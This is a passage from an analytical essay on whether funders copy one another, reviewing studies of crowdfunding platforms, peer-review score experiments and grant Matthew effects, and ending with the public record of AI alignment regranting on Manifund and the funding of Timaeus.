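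The usual remedy is to compare each campaign only with itself. Suppose pledges to a strong company average £2,000 and pledges to a weak one average £500. If a researcher pools the records, large pledges will seem to attract large pledges, but only because most of them went to the strong company. With a fixed-effects method, as economists call it, the researcher instead checks whether a £3,000 pledge to the strong company was followed by more than its usual £2,000. This removes the effect of everything about a campaign that stays the same, including qualities that don't appear in the records, but not the effect of things that change along the way, such as a newspaper article or a founder's email to friends, which may bring in several large pledges within hours.

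To rule those out, researchers look for something that changed the size of an earlier pledge but had nothing to do with the project. Economists call this an instrument, and it serves the same purpose as a planted gift, except that researchers didn't arrange it. Researchers can also use facts that later funders couldn't see. If funders appear to follow an expert even when her expertise is hidden, they must be responding to something else.

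These methods can show that funders followed one another, but not whether they chose well. To judge that, researchers need to know what happened to the projects. Lending sites keep the best records of this because a borrower either repays or doesn't.

### Loans and whether borrowers repaid them

Prosper let people borrow between $1,000 and $25,000 from many small lenders, who got their money back if a request wasn't fully funded. Lenders could see the borrower's credit grade, debts and written explanation, along with the latest contributions. Individual lenders may lack the tools that banks use to check borrowers, as Zhang points out in the Boston Fed's *The Wisdom of Crowdfunding*, so they have good reason to look at what other lenders do.

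Zhang and Liu's *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (2012) tracked loan requests on Prosper as the money came in. Requests that had already raised a lot attracted more, even after Zhang and Liu allowed for fixed differences between requests and for lenders' preference for requests likely to be fully funded.

Zhang and Liu then tested whether lenders considered why others had lent. Suppose two requests have each raised 80% of the money, but one borrower has excellent credit and the other has terrible credit. Good credit is enough to explain the first borrower's support, but the second borrower's supporters must have had some other reason to lend, so a thoughtful lender should give their decisions more weight. A lender who merely imitates would respond to both totals in the same way. Zhang and Liu found that lenders responded more strongly to earlier funding when the borrower had a poor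 credit grade, and less strongly when the borrower's friends had endorsed the request. They also report that this thoughtful kind of herding predicted repayment better than simple imitation did.

Thoughtful lenders can still be wrong, because each may assume that somebody else knows something good about the borrower with terrible credit when they are all making the same assumption. Zhang and Liu's case therefore depends on the repayment records, since the pattern of lending alone can't show that anyone had real information.

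Dambanemuya, Wachs and Horvát examined repayment in more detail, using 27,624 loans that Prosper lenders funded between 2005 and 2008. They measured herding by how closely the size of each contribution resembled the few before it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The typical loan scored very close to zero. Overall, loans with more herding were neither more nor less likely to be repaid.

The link between herding and repayment depended on the lenders' track records. Dambanemuya and colleagues calculated the share of each lender's earlier loans that had been repaid, and averaged this across everyone who contributed to a loan. Their estimates imply that herding went with better repayment if the average was above about 58%, and with worse repayment if it was below. This fits the theory that following an expert helps only if the expert knows a good deal more than the followers.

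However, the averages include every lender on a loan, so they don't show that the successful lenders went first or that the others copied them. Lenders may also have given similar amounts because they had similar budgets. Prosper's loans ran for three years, about as long as the period studied, so lenders could rarely have known how one another's recent loans would turn out, but the track records seem to be based on final outcomes. The lenders with the best records may therefore have been good at choosing borrowers without other lenders being able to tell.

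Herzenstein and co-authors (2011) found that herding among lenders on Prosper increased only until a loan was fully funded, according to *Overfunding and Signaling Effects of Herding Behavior in Crowdfunding* (Kapounek and Kučerová, 2019). That would fit lenders following one another only to get a loan funded, but the interest rate may also explain it. Prosper ran auctions at the time, and further bids on a fully funded loan pushed its rate down.

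Kapounek and Kučerová studied 117,166 lending campaigns on 119 platforms in 37 countries. They compared how fast each campaign raised money each day with how fast others did, and tested whether fast days tended to follow one another. They found herding even after campaigns had met their goals, so the wish to reach a goal can't be the only cause. They worry that herding past the goal leaves the borrower with a bigger debt to repay and may leave other projects short of money. But a campaign spreading by word of mouth would also have several fast days in a row, even if lenders ignored the total.

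### Shares and the size of the last pledge

*Herding in equity crowdfunding* (Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines 69,699 pledges to 710 campaigns on Seedrs, a British site that sells shares in young companies. The data are unusually good for studying herding because Seedrs lists the size of every pledge and lets investors hide their names.

In the raw records, when a pledge was 10% larger, the next one was typically about 3.2% larger. When Åstebro and colleagues compared pledges only within the same campaign and accounted for the four pledges before the latest one, the figure fell to about 0.8%. Most of the raw link therefore didn't come from investors reacting to the latest pledge.

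The instrument comes from the all-or-nothing threshold: when a campaign on Seedrs fails, its investors get their money back, and some of them put it into another company. An investor who has just been refunded £5,000 may make a larger pledge than usual. Later investors see the large pledge but don't know about the refund, so they may take the pledge as a sign of confidence. The method would fail if refunded investors moved as a group from one failed campaign to the next, because their pledges would then be large for a shared reason.

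Using only the variation that came from refunds, Åstebro and colleagues found that a 10% larger pledge made the next one about 1% larger. They describe this as a rise of 10.6% when a pledge doubles, or £127 on an average pledge of £1,202, but their equation implies a rise of about 7.6%, or £92. Refunds could affect fewer than one pledge in ten, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice this size. A second instrument, based on the hidden investment histories of anonymous investors, gave a similar but more precise estimate. Either way, the effect of one pledge is tiny compared with the £174,000 the average company sought.

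Investors also pledged more often soon after a large pledge and less often after a long gap. This is weaker evidence of copying than the effect on pledge size, because Seedrs calculates how "hot" each campaign is, and a burst of money may bring in more visitors. More visitors would not by themselves make each person's pledge larger. Åstebro and colleagues allowed for the hotness score, but it may not capture every source of attention.

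Åstebro and colleagues conclude that investors were learning rationally from one another. Investors did respond to earlier pledges, but they would have behaved in much the same way if they had simply taken the last pledge as a guide to the normal amount. A better test uses the private phase that many companies run before opening to the public. If a company has already raised a lot by then, investors should be fairly sure of their opinion and learn less from each new pledge. The response to the latest pledge was about half as strong in campaigns that had privately raised over 35% of their goal, but the estimates are imprecise enough that this difference could be due to chance.

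### Good companies that never get started

The same researchers built a model in which rational investors reject too many good companies. As in Herrera and Hörner's model, a lack of pledges counts against a company because someone may have looked at it and decided not to invest. Investors become a little more pessimistic with every hour that passes without a pledge, and an unlucky start can set off a rejection cascade.

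The table shows results from one version of the model, in which a fifth of companies are good, up to 30 investors visit, and each may pledge one or two units.

| Funding goal | Good companies funded | Bad companies funded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 47% | 5.5% |
| 10 units | 64% | 2.8% |
| 20 units | 72% | 0.7% |
| 30 units | 74% | 0.2% |
| 40 units | 26% | under 0.1% |

A low goal works badly because a company can reach it with a few lucky pledges, so reaching it is weak evidence of quality and cautious investors hold back. A goal of 40 is too high for the number of people who visit. Even at the best goal shown, a quarter of good companies get nothing, although nearly all of them would be funded if investors shared their signals. The crowd still does much better than if everyone copied the first visitor, which would fund 48% of good companies and 16% of bad ones. But the model overstates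 how well the crowd stops bad companies, because it assumes that 40% of the people who look at one know for certain that it's bad.

The Seedrs records are consistent with such cascades. The 34% of campaigns that succeeded raised an average of 75% of their goal in the first week, while those that failed raised an average of 8% in the first week and 23% in total. But the failed campaigns would have looked the same if their companies were simply bad. Åstebro and colleagues don't know how the companies performed later, so they can't tell how many of the failures were mistakes by investors.

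Experiments with small gifts give them some support. Koning and Model (2014) gave $5, $40 or nothing to new projects on DonorsChoose, an American site for school projects. According to Crosetto and Regner's *It's never too late*, projects given $40 did better than those given nothing, and projects given $5 did worse. Åstebro and colleagues report that a small first contribution also made projects less likely to reach their goals in an experiment by Zaggl and Block. But in the Kickstarter experiments by van de Rijt and co-authors, small gifts helped projects attract another backer. These results may be compatible, because a project can attract one more backer and still miss its goal.

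### Following people who know the subject

Investors on equity sites seem to care who has already invested. Vismara studied the British site Crowdcube and found that early investors, especially those with public profiles, attracted later ones. Hornuf and Schwienbacher found that people on German sites treated investments by larger, more sophisticated investors as useful signals. Crosetto and Regner describe both studies. But well-known investors may choose companies that everyone likes, so it helps to compare cases in which the same sort of investor was recognisable with cases in which they were not.

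In *The “Experts” in the Crowd*, Kim and Viswanathan found such cases on Appbackr, a site where people funded mobile apps by buying copies in advance. Someone might pay 45 cents for a copy and receive 57 cents once it sold. The site paid backers in the order they invested, so latecomers had a worse chance of getting their money back, which gave people a reason not to follow a crowd.

The records cover 532 apps and about $1 million. Kim and Viswanathan looked at two small groups of backers: 67 developers who had also offered their own apps on the site, and 17 heavy investors who had each put in over $2,000. The crowd mainly followed the developers on apps still in development and the heavy investors on apps already on sale. This makes sense, since a developer should be good at judging whether someone can build an app, and an investor who has watched many apps sell should know more about demand.

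Some developers had backed other people's apps before listing their own. Visitors couldn't easily tell then that these backers were developers, and their investments had little influence on the crowd. Once the developers' own apps appeared under the same profile name, other people began to follow their investments. If the developers had merely been choosing apps that were about to become popular, the crowd should have seemed to follow them in both periods. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developers may also have become better judges after launching an app.

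Kim and Viswanathan also obtained later download figures for many of the apps. Those with a developer among their backers averaged 467,000 downloads, those with a heavy investor 173,000, and those with neither 37,000. A few hits can greatly affect such averages. The experts may also have helped promote the apps they invested in. Kim and Viswanathan attribute about 60% of the difference in sales to the kinds of apps the experts chose and the rest to what happened afterwards.

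The 60% figure is based partly on apps' user ratings. Apps still in development had no ratings when the experts chose them, so the experts could not have used ratings to predict those apps' success, and the ratings were partly a result of that success. Good selection could therefore have contributed less or more than 60%.

On Appbackr, even backers who followed the right expert could lose money, because an app might sell enough copies to repay its first backers but not its last. Regrantors aren't repaid in order, but they have a similar problem, since another $10,000 may not achieve anything once an expert has paid for the most useful part of the work.

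The findings on developers and investors suggest that the type of expertise matters as well as the amount. A later funder might reasonably follow an engineer's judgment on whether a piece of software will work, but not on whether anyone will use it. To make that distinction, later funders need to know more about earlier funders than their names and how much they gave.

### Slow starts and late rescues

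On reward sites, money arrives mostly at the beginning and end of a campaign. Kuppuswamy and Bayus found this on Kickstarter, and also found that backing increases as a project nears its goal. Crosetto and Regner saw the same pattern in records of over 100,000 pledges on the German site Startnext. A quarter of pledges came in the first tenth of the campaign.

Many projects on the crowdfunding platform Startnext succeeded after a slow start, which would be rare if people simply copied early backers. Crosetto and Regner compared each project with the average successful one, which had raised about 70% of its goal when three-quarters of its funding period had passed. Among the projects that eventually succeeded, 55% were behind this average at that point. Crosetto and Regner conclude that early pledges only partly determine the outcome.

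The 55% figure is less surprising than it sounds, because in almost any group a large share will be below the average. The success rates are more informative. About 99% of projects at or above the average at that point succeeded, compared with 36% of those below it.

A slow start is a bad sign, but a project can recover from one. Crosetto and Regner report that even projects more than 30 percentage points behind succeeded 39% of the time. That figure excludes projects that never raised more than 10% of their goal, which nobody looking at the page three-quarters of the way through the campaign could have identified. Including them lowers the success rate to 19%.

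Unusually, the projects furthest behind recovered through larger pledges rather than a large crowd at the end. The average pledge rose from €53 to €177, so a few generous people seem to have rescued them. One creator learned afterwards that a stranger had been following the campaign and had given about a quarter of the money in three pledges just before the deadline. Someone who waits to see whether a project needs rescuing is responding to the public record of pledges, but is hardly copying earlier donors.

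Startnext allowed creators to pledge money to their own projects. In 99 cases, the creator's pledge took the total past the goal, and these creators supplied an average of 30% of the money. They may have collected some of it offline. Even so, a researcher who counts every funded project as a success with the crowd will sometimes be wrong.

Crosetto and Regner tested for herding by dividing each campaign into 100 equal periods and asking whether money in one period led to more in the next. In the first tenth of a campaign, each extra €100 was followed by roughly €11 more. They found no general effect in the middle. Near the end, they found an effect only for projects that were far behind, which raised about €3 or €4 more for each extra €100. Their estimate of about €7 for these projects is the difference from the middle of the campaign, when such projects tended to raise less after a period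 in which they had raised more.

The researchers call these bursts information cascades, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish cascades from other herding because they don't know the backers' private signals. The bursts may not be herding at all, since the creators' own messages could have caused them. Of eight successful creators who answered a questionnaire, six had stepped up their social media campaigns towards the end and five had contacted friends, family or acquaintances. Three of the four creators whose projects failed had not increased their efforts.

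### Whether a threshold weakens copying

Cong and Xiao's theory suggests that an all-or-nothing threshold makes people less likely to ignore their own signals. But the threshold could also make them pay more attention to the money already raised, because their pledge counts only if enough others give. *On the Role of Provision Points in Online Crowdfunding* (Burtch, Hong and Liu, 2017) tested which effect is stronger, using records from a large reward site where organisers could choose between an all-or-nothing rule and a keep-it-all rule.

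Visitors were generally more likely to contribute when a campaign had already raised more. This link was significantly weaker under the all-or-nothing rule. Burtch and colleagues knew how many people visited each campaign and what share of them contributed, which most researchers don't know. They could therefore rule out that successful campaigns got more contributions only because more people saw them.

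The organisers chose the rule themselves, however, and those who chose all-or-nothing may have been more confident or better prepared. If their pages explained the project more clearly, visitors would have had less need to look at the total. Burtch and colleagues mention that choosing an all-or-nothing rule may itself be a sign of quality. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of choosing it, a platform would have to assign the rule at random.

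If the rule itself causes the difference, people should copy each other more when a project keeps every gift, as happens with grants that have no threshold.

### Why donors sometimes do the opposite

Burtch, Ghose and Wattal (2013) studied a platform where journalists proposed articles and asked the public to pay for the reporting. According to Crosetto and Regner's description of the study, people contributed less when they saw others contributing more frequently. Burtch, Ghose and Wattal interpret this as crowding out.

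The difference from Seedrs is probably due to what funders get. Investors in a company all earn the same profit per pound. Someone else's pledge may be a sign that the shares are worth buying, and it doesn't make them less valuable to the next person. The journalism platform published the finished articles for everyone, so readers could enjoy an article without paying for it. Once others had paid for most of the reporting, a reader's own contribution mattered less.

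Kickstarter has both buyers and donors. A person who wants a watch has to pay for one even if 1,000 others have already done so. But some people donate without buying anything, and Deb and co-authors (2019), as summarised by Åstebro and colleagues, estimate that donations make up about 28% of Kickstarter's funding. Donations become more frequent towards the end of a campaign and drop to almost zero once it reaches its goal, although projects can still accept them, apparently because donors give to make the project happen. Investors on Seedrs, who seem to want a share in the project, often go on buying at a steady pace after it reaches its goal.

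This also explains why the two sites differ near the deadline. A late visitor to Seedrs who sees that a company is far from its goal may conclude that other investors found something wrong with it. The same shortfall gives a Kickstarter visitor less reason to hold back, because they may want the product regardless of what others think. Åstebro and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need different models for the two kinds of site.

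Research grants are closer to the journalism site than to Seedrs, because published findings are a public good. But funders are less sure of a research project's quality than readers are of an article's appeal, so an earlier grant may encourage other funders as well as crowd them out, as in Vesterlund's model. Their response to the earlier grant should be stronger when they know little about the project and weaker when it has nearly all the money it needs.

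### Which records reveal the quality of the choices

The table ranks the main studies by how much the researchers knew about what happened after the campaigns.

| Study | Later outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Liu | Loan repayment | Thoughtful herding predicted repayment better than imitation |
| Dambanemuya and colleagues | Loan repayment | No overall link with herding; better repayment when lenders had strong records |
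| Kim and Viswanathan | App downloads | Apps backed by experts had more downloads |
| Burtch, Ghose and Wattal | Readers of the finished article | Proposals with more exposure during funding later had more readers |
| Crosetto and Regner | Success of the creator's next campaign | No sign that creators who had pledged to their own projects did worse |
| Åstebro and colleagues | None beyond the campaign | Unknown whether the funded companies did well |

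Repayment is the clearest measure of quality because lenders mainly want their money back. Download and reader counts are less reliable because a campaign can advertise the app or article as well as pay for it. A creator's later campaigns are also a weak guide, since only 125 creators in the Startnext records had run a second project, and backers might support it without knowing how the first had turned out.

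Even repayment records leave out the people who never got a loan. Suppose 50 good borrowers and 50 bad ones apply. Lenders who judge for themselves fund 40 of the good borrowers and 10 of the bad ones, so 80% of the loans are repaid. Lenders who copy one another fund 25 good borrowers and 5 bad ones, so 83% are repaid. Copying would look slightly better in the records, although 15 more good borrowers went without a loan. If Åstebro and colleagues are right that crowds mostly err by turning down good projects, these records leave out the most important mistakes.

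## Expert reviewers and science funders: does expertise protect against copying?

Most of the backers in the platform records were amateurs, but donors choose regrantors for their knowledge of a field, and science agencies choose reviewers for the same reason. An expert's private signal is more accurate than an amateur's, which is a reason to trust it over the crowd. But an expert also sees other experts' decisions, which deserve more weight than an amateur's. In the basic model these two effects cancel out, so a group of equally well-informed experts falls into a cascade as easily as a group of amateurs. The experts' cascade is less likely to be wrong, with an error rate of about 1% if their signals are 90% accurate.

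### When reviewers see other reviewers' scores

Peer review decides who gets research money, but Boudreau notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026) that researchers have done little to test cause and effect in it, so two experiments at an American medical school are especially useful. In the first, *Do experts listen to other experts?* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019), 277 medical school faculty members reviewed 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. Each reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8. The website then showed most of them a range of scores, such as 2–5, supposedly from other reviewers. The experimenters had actually made up these scores so that they were all above or all below the reviewer's own. Reviewers could then change their score.

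Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of reviews, according to a later draft, *Social Influence among Experts*. Most changes were by a single point, and all but one were towards the other reviewers' scores. A comparison group saw only their own scores again and changed none of their 30 reviews.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined these results with a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals on the microbes that live in the human body. The awards were larger, at up to $50,000 each. Reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 9, and the website showed them a randomly chosen score range of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Together, the experiments cover 369 reviewers and 761 reviews.

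These experts moved less than they would have by giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Suppose a reviewer scores a proposal 5 and learns that two equally able reviewers gave it an average of 2. Giving all three scores equal weight would bring the reviewer down two points, to 3. In the experiments, reviewers with middling scores came down by about two-thirds of a point when they saw lower ones. This resembles the urn games, in which people gave up their own signals too rarely. Moving less isn't necessarily a mistake, because a reviewer may think the others care about the wrong things or know less about the topic.

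Both experiments made copying harder than it is on a funding page. Reviewers had to read the proposal and commit to a score before they saw anyone else's. A regrantor who opens a page on Manifund sees the earlier grants at once, and may never investigate the project. Reviewers were anonymous, which removed most of the motive for reputational herding. They also saw no names or reasons, so they had little evidence that the other reviewers were worth following.

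### Who changes their mind

The most highly cited reviewers were harder to sway. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that the top tenth by citations revised their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest. These reviewers may have had good reason to trust their own judgment, but the data don't show it, because a reviewer's citation record had almost no connection with how close their first score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores. That average could be wrong, and the researchers had no independent measure of which proposals were good.

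Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men with similar careers, and the difference was largest in fields with few women. Women's first scores were about as close to the average as men's, and women reported about as much confidence in them. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education (*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*) that considering other opinions is generally good, but he found it concerning that some groups did so more than others. Reviewers who are least willing to revise have extra influence on the final scores. If regrantors behave the same way, a group's agreement may mostly reflect the opinion of its most eminent members, even when nobody intends to follow them.

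Reviewers revised their scores 48% of the time when the other scores supposedly came from their own discipline and 46% when they came from another, so the type of expert made little difference. Backers on Appbackr, by contrast, followed developers on some apps and heavy investors on others. The reviewers may have ignored the short on-screen label naming the discipline, or they may have thought both disciplines were relevant to proposals that combined medicine with data science.

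### Whether low scores pull harder than high ones

Lane and colleagues conclude that bad news influences reviewers more than good news. The table shows the average change in a reviewer's score, compared with the change among reviewers who saw scores in line with their own.

| Reviews compared | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middling first scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
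| Middling scores, allowing for the exact first score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Same, also comparing each reviewer's own reviews with one another | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The first row makes the experimental evidence for this look stronger than it is. Reviewers who gave the top score could only be shown lower scores, and those who gave the bottom score only higher ones, so the direction was random only for reviewers who gave middle scores. The second row covers those reviewers, and there the two effects are nearly equal. The gap is wider in the last two rows, but the published standard errors suggest that even there it could be due to chance.

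In the first experiment, reviewers who gave middling scores revised them about half the time, whether the other scores were higher or lower. The imbalance appeared at the ends of the scale, where reviewers lowered 64% of very good scores but raised only 24% of very bad ones. A reviewer who gives a very bad score may have found a fatal flaw, which is still there even if other reviewers are enthusiastic. A very good score may just mean that the reviewer hasn't found a flaw yet. If so, holding on to low scores more firmly than high ones is a reasonable response to the evidence.

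Reviewers' explanations partly fit this reading. In the second experiment, 85% of the comments that followed lower scores were about the proposal itself, compared with 74% after higher scores. One reviewer who cut a score from 5 to 3 wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a major influence on gut microbes. Disagreement may have led this reviewer to re-examine the proposal rather than copy others to avoid the work. But people can also decide to change a score first and look for a justification afterwards. Another reviewer openly deferred, citing a lack of expertise and a wish to "reflect enthusiasm of other reviewers".

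### What happens to unusual proposals

A risky proposal is likely to divide reviewers. Suppose every reviewer gives a safe proposal 5 out of 8, while half give a risky one 8 and half give it 2. Both proposals average 5. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and revise by a point at the rates found in the first experiment, the 8s fall to an average of 7.36 and the 2s rise to 2.24. The risky proposal now averages 4.8 and ranks below the safe one. With the nearly equal effects in the table's second row, its average would fall by only about 0.03 of a point, which would matter little except in a tie.

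This is an inference, because Lane and colleagues measured neither how risky the proposals were nor how the projects turned out. They did look at whether revisions could change the winners, using 160 reviews in which the made-up scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Four of ten winners in the first competition and two of five in the second would have lost their place. These rankings rest on only about two reviews per proposal, so small revisions could easily reorder them. Nothing indicates whether the new winners were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

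The revisions also reduced the typical spread of scores for a proposal, by 12% in the first experiment and 17% in the second. Anyone who saw only the revised scores would overestimate how many reviewers had independently reached the same view.

Unusual proposals can get low scores even when reviewers never see one another's ratings. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them independently. More novel proposals ranked lower, and reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point to how agencies combine scores. Novel ideas seldom get high ratings from every reviewer, so an agency that funds the highest averages will tend to pass them over. Hiding earlier scores would prevent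 copying but would not solve this problem. A regranting platform avoids part of it, since one enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project that everyone else dislikes.

### When one grant leads to another

Science funders also see something like a public history when an application lists the researcher's earlier grants. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "Matthew effect" to the tendency of recognition to go to scientists who already have it. As with crowdfunding, it is hard to tell whether funders are copying earlier decisions, because people who win early grants may be better researchers.

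Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, avoided this problem by using the cut-off in a Dutch competition for recent PhDs. The funder ranked applicants by their review scores and gave about €250,000 to everyone above a certain rank. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost identical scores, so largely luck separated them, and comparing them works much like an experiment that gives out money at random.

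| | Just below the cut-off | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won, as a share of those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Were full professors by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much from later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. But they had not published more or been cited more, so later reviewers were probably not rewarding work that the first grant had made possible.

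Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying. Most of those who skipped the next competition hadn't left academia or moved abroad. The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of how much this contributed. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing 30% of the gap. If winners had applied as rarely as losers and kept their 44% success rate, about 18% of them would have won, closing roughly half of it. Either way, a substantial part of the gap remains. These estimates assume that the people who would have changed their behaviour were typical applicants, which may be wrong if the losers who gave up had the weakest ideas.

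The rest of the gap may come from reviewers who treated the earlier grant as a mark of quality. Bol and colleagues lean towards this explanation, but they acknowledge that winners may have used their extra time and money to write better proposals. If reviewers did rely on the earlier grant, that could have been sensible on average, because grant winners as a whole are stronger than losers. It could still have been unfair to people near the cut-off, because a reviewer who sees only that someone won can't tell whether they came first or barely made it. In the basic cascade model, too, people see earlier yes-or-no decisions but not how close they were.

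Larger and more recent data suggest that reviewers play a smaller part. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied over 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won funding later. Among applicants close to the cut-off, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap that could be due to chance. Winners were more likely to apply again, with an estimated 36% of those of average quality doing so within five years, compared with 29% of similar losers. Reviewers did not give winners clearly higher scores. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, the Research on Research Institute, which ran the study, attributes the Matthew effect largely to winners applying more often and not to reviewers favouring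 them.

A simulation offers slight further evidence that discouragement causes the Matthew effect. In *Science Utopia?* (2026), language models played scientists competing for grants. Every applicant near the cut-off kept applying, and narrow winners got no detectable extra funding over the next three simulated years. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable advantage, and simulated reviewers may not be impressed by the same things as human ones.

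If this explanation is right, applicants are the people who respond most to an earlier decision. They may take one rejection as a verdict on their work when it was mostly bad luck. On a funding platform, a founder whose page attracts no funding could draw the same conclusion and withdraw a good project before later funders could judge it.

### Whether funders follow other funders

The six-funder study can't show whether one agency copies another, because it counted only later applications to the same funder. One of its public reviewers asked why the researchers hadn't followed applicants from one funder to the next. The Dutch study included both European and national grants, but its €180,000 figure combines them.

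Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, come a little closer by looking at researchers' total income. They compared 408 people who won early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016 with 406 who reached the final stage and lost. After adjustment for differences such as age and earlier funding, winners later brought in more research income than losers. Winners as a group had no more publications or citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost.

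This fits the idea that other funders treat an award as an endorsement, but it would also fit winners applying more often. The researchers probably widened the gap, too, by excluding 45 losers from the comparison group. These 45 had won an early-career award from another funder and were especially likely to do well later. The researchers also didn't compare applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, so the gap may partly reflect strengths that the final panel noticed but that don't appear in the data. A better test would show the same application to reviewers at a second agency and tell only some of them, chosen at random, that the first agency had funded the applicant.

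### When amateurs fund research

Scientific crowdfunding puts research proposals in front of people who mostly can't judge the science, so they might rely on experts or on one another. Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi (2019), in *Crowdfunding scientific research*, examined 725 campaigns on Experiment.com, the largest site of this kind, where campaigns receive money only if they reach their funding goal. Just under half reached it.

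The sums were small. The median campaign goal was $3,500, and the median successful campaign raised about $3,100. Successful campaigns raised $4.37 million in total, but 60% of that went to one project on Batten disease, a rare inherited disorder. Many of the others would have paid for little more than a pilot study.

Scientific credentials did not help much. Students below doctoral level succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 33% for associate and full professors, and students' lower funding goals accounted for only part of this difference. Listing earlier publications had little connection with success. Backers may have wanted to help young scientists, or professors may have brought mainly ideas that agencies had already rejected. If the second explanation is right, amateurs could have reached the same verdict as the experts without knowing what the experts had decided.

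The best sign that backers might follow experts is that campaigns displaying an endorsement from a scientist or another supporter had 2.7 times the odds of success of otherwise similar campaigns. But campaigns whose creators posted updates had 3.8 times the odds, which suggests that creators' effort explains a good deal of their success. An energetic creator is more likely to ask for an endorsement, post updates and email everyone they know.

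None of this shows whether backers copied earlier backers. Sauermann and colleagues collected the information on the campaign pages after the outcome was known. They had the final total but not the order, timing or size of the pledges, so they couldn't check whether one pledge led to the next. Press coverage is ambiguous too, because journalists may have written about a campaign after it had started to do well.

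The #SciFund Challenge, a series of campaigns that scientists organised in 2011 and 2012, provides slightly better evidence. *To Crowdfund Research, Scientists Must Build an Audience for Their Work* (Byrnes, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 159 projects raised $252,811 under a keep-it-all rule and that 37% reached their goal. In the first round, projects got one gift for every 108 page views before they reached their goal and one for every 21 afterwards, so visitors seemed about five times as willing to give to a project that had already succeeded.

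The first-round figure is uncertain because only ten projects had reached their goal. In the next two rounds, projects got roughly one gift for every 56 views before the goal and one for every 27 after it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The mix of visitors may also have changed, since projects often reach their goal because their creators contacted many friends, some of whom visit the page only afterwards. When the organisers asked 118 participants what had worked, family and friends were among the most common answers, along with personal networks. These people may have given because they knew the creator, regardless of the earlier gifts shown on the page.

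## The public record of AI alignment funding

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has an unusually informative funding record because some of its funders explain their grants in public. Their explanations include details that platform records usually leave out, such as what a funder already knew about the applicant, whose opinion they trusted and how they chose the amount. But funders write these explanations after deciding, and nobody has to explain a decision not to give.

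### Manifund's budgets and plans

Manifund borrowed the idea of regranting from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund gave away about $100 million in six months and kept its regrantors' identities private. Manifund launched its programme in 2023 with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and made everything about its grants public. It started with 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000.

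Manifund reports in its review of that year that five regrantors with large budgets initiated five grants and supported 15, while 11 with small budgets initiated 11 and supported 41. These figures don't show how often regrantors followed one another, because regrantors also funded projects that had applied through the website. Until the last weeks of the year, much of the money in the large budgets looked likely to go unspent. Three regrantors then made a rush of recommendations. A year-end deadline can bunch grants together even if regrantors aren't learning from one another.

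In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund wants to raise at least $2 million, which would let 10 to 15 people start with $100,000 each. Its target is $5 million, which could give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Manifund also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as self-funded regrantors. They should feel less pressure to protect their reputations by following others, because no donor can take their budget away.

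In its 2025 announcement, Manifund argued that public write-ups benefit grantees by giving them "social proof", which helps them raise money and hire people later. It had also expected regrantors who made good grants to attract donations to their budgets, but very little came in during 2023.

### How Timaeus got its money

The best-documented case is Timaeus, the organisation that grew out of Hoogland's project. Its later funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Jaan Tallinn finances, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. The table follows a Manifund timeline, except for the last date, which comes from Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

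| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors gave $143,200 |
| Autumn 2023 | SFF gave $455,000 |
| 2024 | SFF and funders on Manifund gave more |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million |
| June 2026 | Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation |
| July 2026 | Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving |

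Of the first $143,200, Hubinger gave $100,000, Kidd gave $20,000, and Weinberg and a fourth regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave the remaining $23,200. The other three all gave after Hubinger, but Weinberg's money followed his because it was a matching gift. Manifund reported in 2023 that she had been excited about the project and had offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and that Hubinger accepted the offer. Her enthusiasm may have influenced him, although Manifund later wrote that she gave because of his endorsement.

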